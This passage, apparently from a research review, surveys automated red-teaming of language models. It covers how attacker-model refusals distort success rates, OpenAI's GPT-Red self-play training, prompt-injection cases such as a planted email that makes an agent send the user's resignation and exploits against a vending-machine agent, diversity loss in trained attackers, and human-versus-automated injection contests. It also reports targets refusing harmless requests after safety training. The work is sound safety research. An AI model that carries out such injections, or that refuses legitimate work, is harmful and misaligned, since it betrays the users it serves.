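Models rarely refuse other offensive work. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen coding model 100 times each against a server with three deliberate weaknesses: a flawed practice website, a guessable password and a file store open to anyone. In each run, the model chose a command, saw the result and chose another, for up to 25 steps, and none of the 400 runs contained a lasting refusal.

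An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem withdrew the figure after checking the full logs, because all 91 responses counted as refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded service. The test program had recorded almost any failed response from Anthropic as a refusal. This mistake is easy to make in an automated test because a refusal and an outage both leave the program without a usable attack.

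*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of work, found 6 refusals (0.93%) in 648 runs in which models had to write or revise an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It found none in the stages where models looked for weaknesses or decided which to attack.

Penetration testing and writing prompt attacks both require a model to trust that the person asking has the right to break into the target, and to learn from failed attempts. But penetration testing is an established profession with standard tools, and Erdem's models ran those tools against a well-known training site. They didn't have to write a persuasive message or handle a request for forbidden content, as the author of a jailbreak does. A low refusal rate in a penetration test is therefore weak evidence that the same model will write jailbreaks. It may be better evidence that the model will write prompt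 injections, where the attacker's goal can be an ordinary action such as forwarding a file.

Erdem's prompt described the work as an authorised test, and the program repeated this once if a model refused in the first two steps. Erdem never ran the test without this claim, so the study can't show whether it made any difference. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the competition data, in which claims of authorisation went with more refusals. The models and tasks also differed, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers that Erdem would not have.

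### How refusals change the success rate

Suppose a tester asks for T attacks, the attacker model refuses R times, and S of the attacks it does write succeed. If refusals count as failures, then

S/T = (1 − R/T) × S/(T − R),

or, in words, the reported ASR is the share of requests the attacker accepted multiplied by its ASR on the attacks it made. This can reverse the order of two attackers:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
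|---|---|---|
| Attacks requested | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 25 | 0 |
| Attacks sent to the target | 75 | 100 |
| Successes | 30 | 32 |
| ASR with refusals as failures | 30% | 32% |
| ASR on attacks sent | 40% | 32% |

B gets the higher score even though A writes better attacks. A firm choosing between the two as they stand may reasonably prefer B, because it finds slightly more successes per request. But someone who wants to know how well the target resists attacks should not count the 25 attacks that the target never received.

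The service failures in Erdem's study had the same effect on a larger scale. The outage cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and Claude exploited all three weaknesses in every other run. Its success rate was therefore 61% over all runs but 100% over the uninterrupted ones.

Mazeika and colleagues' ASR formula divides by the number of test cases, meaning inputs for the target. An attacker refusal doesn't produce a real test case, so it arguably shouldn't count. But a program may pass the refusal along to the target, which then receives an apology instead of an attack and answers politely, and the judge correctly finds nothing harmful. *PentestEval* avoids this by repeating any run in which the model refused and leaving the refusal out of the score.

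Leaving out refusals fully solves the problem only if the missing attacks would have succeeded as often as the others. If they might have done better or worse, the table shows only that attacker A would have had between 30 and 55 successes in 100 with no refusals, since none, some or all of the 25 missing attacks could have worked.

Some evidence suggests that refusals aren't random. All six refusals in *PentestEval* came when a model had to write or revise an exploit. After giving up on GPT-4, Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker for the purpose and ran it in 15 conversations, five with each of three targets. It still refused three times, always when the goal involved malicious code. Developers most need to test dangerous requests like these, and a single average can hide that an attacker skipped them.

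All three of those refusals also came in conversations with the same target, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's remaining caution. If so, an adaptive attacker that reads the target's replies could refuse more often against a cautious target and exaggerate that target's advantage over the others. The effect was probably small in this study. Gemini's conversations had about 41 turns in total, and it had one fewer jailbreak than Claude Opus 4.6, one in five against two in five.

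Extra attempts can make up for some refusals. If an attacker model is asked for 50 independent attacks, each with a 2% chance of working, it has a 64% chance of at least one success. Refusing a quarter of the requests at random lowers that chance to 53%. This is a loss of about a sixth, and it would be smaller if each attack were more likely to work. Extra attempts are probably one reason GPT-5.1 could have refusals in 84% of its OpenClaw tasks and still succeed in 56.7% of those with direct attacks. They don't help in scenarios where the attacker always refuses.

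A report that gives the number of attacks requested, refused and sent lets readers calculate both success rates. It should also count service errors separately, as Erdem's correction shows.

### Choosing an attacker

The simplest option is a publicly available model that seldom refuses. *PentestEval* and the self-play study both suggest that testers can find one for some tasks. Using such a model adds little risk of misuse, because criminals can already use it, and other researchers can repeat the test. However, the tester ends up choosing an attacker more for its willingness than its skill. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a jailbreak study, used only Qwen3 models because most of the others it tried refused, sometimes by filling in the required form without including an attack. Many published success rates may therefore reflect what one or two model families can do. A willing but weaker attacker can also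 miss a great deal, as Google's weaker models did against Gemini 4 Argon.

A helpful-only model, like the one Wallace and colleagues used, has the ability of a leading model but rarely refuses. It is probably the most informative general-purpose attacker for a developer testing its own model. It is also the most dangerous to lose control of, because a stolen copy could help with nearly any harmful request, not only attacks on other models. Outsiders can't normally use such a model, so they have to take the developer's results on trust.

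Purpose-trained attackers such as GPT-Red pose a narrower risk, but they could still do damage if criminals obtained them. Withholding their existing attacks would then give little protection, since the models could write more. Training also doesn't guarantee a reliable attacker. Owiredu-Ashley's model, trained on single messages, lost track of its goal in conversations of more than about 15 turns. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights, which wastes attempts just as refusals do.

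The remaining option is vetted access, in which a developer checks who the testers are and relaxes some safeguards for them. The risk is easier to contain than with a downloadable model, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. The testers get a stronger attacker, but they depend on the developer's permission, which is awkward if they want to publish unflattering results about its products.

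### What developers allow

OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for computer security, which it announced in February 2026 in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. It promised defenders less friction but kept the ban on unauthorised testing. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company began to extend the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive about security work.

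By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, and verified defenders had more precise ones. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, with stronger checks on who used it. Approved users still met some refusals, and they were allowed to test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. They couldn't pass their access on to customers, so a company that sells a scanner could not have used that access to run its customers' tests.

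These rules concern computer systems in general. They mention red teaming but not jailbreak tests of AI models, so a tester can't assume that approval for red teaming covers jailbreak tests. OpenAI also concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks on identity and purpose are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic's policy requires users to get the company's authorisation before they intentionally bypass the guardrails in its products, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection. Another clause forbids using Claude to get around the guardrails of other companies' services. An outside tester could therefore break the first rule by attacking Claude without authorisation, and the second by using Claude to attack a competitor's model.

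The same policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program. It isn't clear how the research exception applies to the firm with the email assistant, because the firm owns the application but not the model inside it, and the exception appears in the section on computer systems, not the one that restricts jailbreaking. Such a firm would be wise to get written permission before it starts.

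## How are models trained as attackers, and do targets trained against them become safer?

A model that is willing to attack may still be bad at it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to attack GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, in conversations of up to five turns. The ordinary model succeeded on 60% of the requests, and a version that no longer refused succeeded on 55%. After training as an attacker, the model succeeded on 91%.

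Developers also use trained attackers to produce training data. In adversarial training, they show a target the attacks and reward it for resisting them, hoping that it will resist other attacks too. The results seem to depend heavily on how varied the attacks are.

### OpenAI's earlier attackers

The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 put the word "invisible" into 78% of its questions because such questions worked. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to write new attacks that failed. To address this, OpenAI had a language model brainstorm things that ChatGPT should refuse to help with, such as stealing a car. A separate attacker model then earned a reward for getting ChatGPT to help, and an additional reward if the attack differed from its past attempts.

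By December 2025, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its web browser, Atlas (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator and get back a full record of what the agent would have done, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. Some of its attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

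OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users, with stronger safeguards around it. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so the evidence that a trained attacker can find serious faults is stronger than the evidence that retraining fixes them.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They say this is the largest documented safety training run.

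GPT-Red is allowed to change only a small part of what the target reads, but it has a lot of information about the target. It is usually given the user's latest message and the original version of the text it can change. It can try attacks on the target a limited number of times, and it is sometimes given everything the target did in response, along with the probabilities the target assigned to its words. The stranger who writes to the email assistant would have much less information.

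The researchers made most of the training scenarios by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing the web, reading email and writing code. A task becomes a red-teaming scenario once the attacker can write part of what the target reads. The method is called self-play because attacker and targets learn at the same time. With the email assistant as the target, one round would go like this:

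1. The training program picks a task, such as answering the overnight emails, and a target model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send out a private file.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the target and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
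5. The program inserts the final attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores the attacker and the target separately.
7. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts both models according to their scores.

The separate scores matter most for indirect injections. The attacker is rewarded if its attack is valid and achieves the goal, while the target has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task. If the target protects the file by refusing to open any email, both models fail. With a single score that gave the target whatever the attacker lost, the target could have won by refusing to work.

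In direct injections, the attacker and target usually receive opposite rewards, because the target either breaks the rule or keeps it. For jailbreaks, the program scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the target for lowering it.

Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled version of the experiment, using direct injections and a less capable target. They trained targets against three kinds of attacker: a model given instructions but no attack training, the same kind of model that could also query the target, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The targets in the self-play runs improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests at the end. The attacker's success rate fell when the target learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later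 versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the target, so they apparently kept old skills while learning new ones.

### Why one target narrows the attacks

In preliminary runs with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If one attack reliably works on the only target, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding another.

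The researchers therefore added more targets, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. A trick that worked on one model could fail on another, so the attacker had to find out what each model was vulnerable to. To check whether it did, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. Many attacks worked well only on some models, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them.

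This experiment shows that attacks vary between targets, but it doesn't measure how many techniques the attacker uses on any one target. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even within a single scenario, but they judged this by reading the attacks. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) object that such judgements can't be compared between attackers, and propose instead counting how many techniques from a published list succeed.

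### A coding agent and a vending machine

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on ten data-theft tasks that it had not used in training. The target was a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. Ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked the same agent with the same tools, and the researchers ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder tasks and used less text.

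GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of attack training. Part of that effect may be a greater willingness to attack, since ordinary GPT-5.5 has had refusal training and could have held back. The comparison also used only ten tasks against one small model, which is too few for a reliable success rate.

In the second trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation in which to practise. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards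 were being tested when it published the result.

The trial shows that attacks developed in a good simulation can work on the live system. A criminal would first have to build that simulation, which would be harder without OpenAI's knowledge of the system.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of its next model, GPT-5.6. The published results vary widely. The table shows all of them as failure rates, including those that Wallace and colleagues report as the share of attacks resisted.

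| Test | Where the attacks came from | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, in held-out environments | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | An earlier attacker that specialised in them | 4.1% |
| Indirect injections in scenarios from a public contest | GPT-Red, with access to the target | Under 4% |
| Hardest held-out sets | Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
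| Indirect injections from the same contest | Human testers, replayed | 0% |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's announcement and is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including many that might have failed against any recent model. Some of the hardest held-out attacks, by contrast, were selected for their success rate. The researchers measured how often each attack worked on a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the test.

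Other hard sets tested GPT-5.6 on unfamiliar work. The researchers held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from the robustness training. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in a web page may not distrust them in a software project's files. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the set. This range doesn't measure how much the model improved during training.

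The type of injection also matters, because a direct injection conflicts with an explicit rule, whereas an indirect one may look like part of the user's task. But results on the two direct tests also differ by a factor of about 80, so an average over all direct injections can hide a class of attack that works far more often than the rest.

Scoring errors also account for some failures. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible. If the hardest sets were scored by the same standard as training, a target that resisted the injection but failed to finish the user's task would also have counted as a failure.

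GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than OpenAI's older models on these tests. On the attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, GPT-5.1 failed 94.8% of the time. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The controlled self-play experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, though it used a smaller model and only direct injections.

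### Testing a target with the attacker that trained it

If GPT-Red never uses a certain technique, that technique will be missing from both the training data it produces for GPT-5.6 and the tests it runs. GPT-5.6 can then score almost perfectly on those tests and still be easy to break for an attacker who uses that technique.

Damianakis and Psounis express the general problem as an inequality. Let C be all classes of attack, let S be the classes a test includes, and let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a determined attacker limited to class c. Then

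min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

Leaving a class of attack out of a test can make the target's worst result look better than it is, but never worse. For example, if a target survives 99% of scenarios against one class, 95% against a second and 50% against a third, a test that omits the third class gives a worst result of 95% instead of 50%.

In an example from Anthropic, early versions of one of its models had learned to recognise injections in tool results, but this training made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

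The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then learned from GPT-Red's attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that the attacker should instead adapt to the finished defence. GPT-Red's attacks were still adaptive, because it could revise them during the tests, but it had developed its skills by attacking older models. A harder test would resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target, or use an attacker that another team had trained separately.

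The human testers' attacks are independent of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once the researchers had corrected one grading error. But those attacks were static and written against older models. GPT-Red had found working attacks in far more of the contest's scenarios than the human testers did, so the human attacks were probably an easier test.

### Does the target also refuse harmless requests?

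A target can become harder to attack by losing general capability or refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI says in its announcement that it tested GPT-5.6's general capabilities and gave the model tasks designed to reveal needless refusals. The company reports no loss of capability and concludes that the extra robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for these tests, so readers can't tell how small a change they would have detected.

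Bullwinkel and colleagues do give figures for their smaller models. They trained an attacker and a target in turn, switching every ten steps, with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of attacks, and each attack gets a reward r. The algorithm then calculates

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. It makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed and a success is worth 1, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every attack gets zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

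In the actual reward scheme, a judge model scored how harmful and relevant the target's reply was and whether the attack kept to the original request. The target earned rewards for deflecting attacks and for giving useful answers to harmless questions. The first four columns of results show how often harmful prompts worked on the target. The last two show how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

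| Target (Qwen2.5 7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained against a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The stronger attacker produced the more robust target on all four tests, although the difference was small on DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone, because a target learns little from attacks it can easily resist. Without this step, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% over three runs, but the runs varied so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

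They conclude that their training preserves the target's willingness to help. The XSTest results support this, since the drop to 93.6% is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. But the target's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 0.8% before training to 4.4% after training against the smaller attacker and 11.2% after training against the larger one. For many products, refusing one in nine of these requests would be a noticeable drawback.

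AdvGame, which also trains two models against each other, cut the attack success rate to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN, but its target answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests.

All four safety tests use fixed prompts. They show that the target learned to resist attacks it hadn't trained on, but not how well it would resist an attacker that kept revising its prompts.

### What small attackers can learn

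Few testers could afford to train something like GPT-Red, but a small attacker can also improve a great deal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model with the usual safety training, as an attacker. They took its goals from garak, an open-source scanner, and held some out of training.

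| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| Not used in training | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training raised the attacker's score by 51 percentage points on familiar goals but by fewer than 9 on new ones. Another version of the attacker did better on the new goals, scoring 37.8%. A language model judged attacks on the familiar goals, while garak's own detection programs judged the rest, so scores are directly comparable only within each group. On some of the new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the automated preparation had changed the goal into something garak's programs weren't designed to detect.

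Success on some new goals peaked early in training and then declined, which suggests that the attacker began to specialise in the familiar ones. An attacker can also specialise in its target. According to *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly on new models. The paper's system, PIMiner, builds a library of strategies during training and can use them on an unfamiliar target without further training. With about ten queries per scenario on AgentDojo, it succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

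Microsoft's attackers are a counterexample. The 14-billion-parameter attacker was trained against GPT-4.1 but succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three small open models that were not used in its training. Those results are for jailbreaks, whereas Wang and colleagues studied prompt injections, and small open models may simply be easy to break.

An attacker can also do well without training. Damianakis and Psounis gave an ordinary language model a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, had it try each one, and let it revise the failures. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, one version of their method had a higher success rate than the trained attacker PIMiner with equal resources, and a lower one than CtH, another trained attacker. Including training time, each attempt took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for the three other attackers they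 tested.

### How attacks become less varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker became repetitive during training. They tried two published methods for encouraging varied word choice, but neither solved the problem. They suspect this repetition explains why the target improved least on DAN, whose jailbreaks looked unlike the ones the target had trained on.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) measured the effect. Tava, also at Microsoft, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for 12 rounds. Each round updated the attacker twice and the target once. The attacker earned a reward for successful attacks, with no bonus for variety.

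At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings ended up close together. Tava then calculated

diversity retained = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained),

where d_b is the average distance between pairs of attacks for request b. A value of 100% means the trained attacker's attacks are as spread out as they were at the start. Success is the share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained Phi-4-mini.

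| Round | Run 1: diversity | Run 1: success | Run 2: diversity | Run 2: success | Run 3: diversity | Run 3: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 108% | 42% | 84% | 4% | 79% | 35% |
| 8 | 67% | 92% | 77% | 38% | 79% | 58% |
| 12 | 63% | 85% | 61% | 58% | 63% | 77% |

By round 12, diversity had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs, while success remained far above its starting level. A tester who watched only the success rate would have thought the attacker was improving. Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, once to 166% of its starting value, so a short experiment could have missed the decline.

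None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used stories or hypothetical situations, but 63% of successes near the end of training did. Some runs narrowed more than others. In the first, this family of attacks made up 79% of successes after the last update, while the attacker in the third still regularly used four families.

Part of the measured decline may come from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the decline was 28% to 32%. Tava also decided to stop at round 12 after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical intervals look more certain than they are. No run used a fixed target, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together causes the narrowing or whether reinforcement learning alone would have caused it.

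In this experiment, the attacker learned faster than the target. The attacker typically succeeded in about 4% of its attempts against the current version of the target over the first three updates, and in about 40% over the last three. Training a target against an attacker doesn't guarantee that the target becomes safer if the attacker learns faster.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that rewarding variety directly sometimes made their attacker both more varied and more successful on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. Among their ordinary trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so success doesn't always come at the expense of variety.

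### Training on the same attack many times

An attacker that uses only a narrow range of attacks can still succeed a very large number of times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH that tested whether these successes make good training data. The researchers ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

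| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The model that had more attacks to learn from was easier to hijack. The difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model, so the hijacking rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

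The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but these compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could pass them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of attacks may therefore contain only a few ideas. An experiment by He and colleagues with two repeated templates had a similar result.

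Repetition may not be the whole explanation, because the two collections differed in other ways, including the tools that produced them. A cleaner test would change the variety of attacks but not their number. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study that did roughly this and found that, with the amount of training data fixed, covering more skills improved resistance to unseen attacks. They also cite a comparison of two searches. The one with the higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) found 24 distinct vulnerabilities while the other found 81, so a developer who chose by success rate would have picked the poorer source of training data.

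The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team built PIPETTE to avoid the problem. Like He and colleagues' RETA, it gives the attacker an extra reward for a new technique and trains the target to check each action against the user's request. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that revised their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, so its resistance didn't come from abandoning the user's work.

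## Do automated attackers find what human testers find?

Two comparisons of human and automated attackers reached opposite results. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that people in a public contest broke all 29 scenarios also given to the researchers' evolutionary search, which broke 69% of them. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a different contest, compared with 13% for humans.

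Attacker models improved in the nine months between these reports, but the two teams also seem to have measured human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if anyone in the crowd broke it, while OpenAI's 13% is probably an average over individual attacks.

### How the contests worked

Microsoft ran its contest, LLMail-Inject, from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant, as the stranger did in the earlier example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 levels, which combined four mailbox set-ups, five defences and two models. To win a level, a participant had to write an email that reached the assistant, got past the defence and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

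Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes a contest in which participants knew which defence they faced but couldn't read the assistant's reply. After each attempt, they got five yes-or-no results, such as whether the defence had caught the email and whether the recipient was correct. They could also submit emails by program, so the contest wasn't purely a test of human attackers.

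Nasr and colleagues built their contest on AgentDojo, with ten models and five defences. They hid the models' names from participants and didn't tell them that a defence might be present. Shorter attacks scored more points, so participants had a reason to keep working on a scenario they had already broken.

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest that OpenAI later copied, over three weeks in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes its 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. Participants saw the conversation so far and the harmful action they had to trigger. They wrote the part of a web page, file or message that an attacker could control, watched the agent's response, and could try again before submitting an attack for judging. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded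 only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer.

| Contest | Participants | Main prizes | Attempts | Success per attempt | Hidden from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | $10,000 | 370,724 | 0.8% | The assistant's reply |
| Nasr and colleagues' contest | Over 500 | $14,600 | – | 0.0% to 43.7%, depending on model and defence | The model's name and any defence |
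| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on model | The model's name |

Low success rates per attempt understate how much of each contest people eventually solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the Arena, 0.5%, but people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. In LLMail-Inject, the two highest-scoring teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*. The winner, who worked alone, would have liked to read the assistant's replies, since a real attacker could practise on a private account first.

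LLMail-Inject also shows why so many attempts fail. About half of the emails got past the defences, but only 4% of those led the assistant to try to send a message, compared with 19% of the emails that the defences caught. Wording strong enough to control the assistant was apparently also easier to detect. Teams that eventually beat a detector needed an average of 89 attempts against the weakest of the three and 506 against the strongest, a language model acting as a judge.

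Microsoft then improved the defences, blocked known attacks and ran a second phase. The success rate per attempt fell to 0.3%, and nobody broke the stronger model, GPT-4o mini, when it had all the defences. This was only one configuration, but it shows that human attackers don't always succeed.

### A crowd against one search

A large crowd can break nearly every scenario even if each member usually fails. If each of 100 people has an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 95%.

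Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search only once per scenario, while the human testers had many fresh starts. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because every run might fail on the hardest scenarios.

Query counts are also hard to compare. The best participant needed as few as 50, whereas the search reached 69% with 800. But Nasr and colleagues seem to count queries separately for each participant, so 100 people using 50 queries each would have made 5,000 in total.

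Comparing the search with individuals removes the crowd's advantage. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. Three people are a tiny sample, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario. But the result suggests that in 2025 the search was already competitive with a persistent contestant, though not with the whole crowd.

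The human testers also didn't know that a defence might be present, whereas the automated search had access to the filters' confidence scores. To score points, the testers had to achieve the attacker's goal and still let the agent finish the user's task, but the comparison with the search counted only the attacker's goal.

Contest results are a poor measure of defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much more vulnerable. People may have reused attacks that had already worked without the defence, or submitted more variations once they had found one that worked. An automated attacker that starts from scratch in both conditions gives a cleaner comparison.

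### What does the 13% measure?

OpenAI recreated the Arena contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement, OpenAI describes 13% as the share of scenarios in which humans succeeded, but Wallace and colleagues compare average attack success rates in their paper. The original contest's data fit the paper's description better.

Gray Swan's collection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario. Twelve scenarios could account for at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. If OpenAI had pooled the human results as Nasr and colleagues did, the human figure should have been at least 32%, unless OpenAI's version was much harder than the original or used only some of the scenarios.

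The 13% also can't be the share of all human attempts that succeeded, since no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5%. It could be an average over a selected set of attacks, such as the ones people submitted for judging (12.8% of these succeeded across all the models) or the ones in Gray Swan's collection. Most attacks in the collection were made against other models. If OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1, the human attacks were largely fixed, while GPT-Red could adapt.

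The 84% for GPT-Red is therefore good evidence that it beat the typical human attack, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a team of skilled people with the same target and plenty of time.

Most contestants didn't concentrate on GPT-5.1. The contest had 13 models under random names, and GPT-5.1 appeared only in the second of the two main waves. The 50 most active people made about 88% of all attempts. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each person would have made only about ten at each pairing of model and scenario.

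The contest was also harder because attackers had to hide the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer hid the attack in only 53% of those cases, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting only the harmful action would have recorded about twice as many successes against Gemini and four times as many against Claude. GPT-Red's result would be less impressive if OpenAI's version left out this requirement.

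### Access to the target

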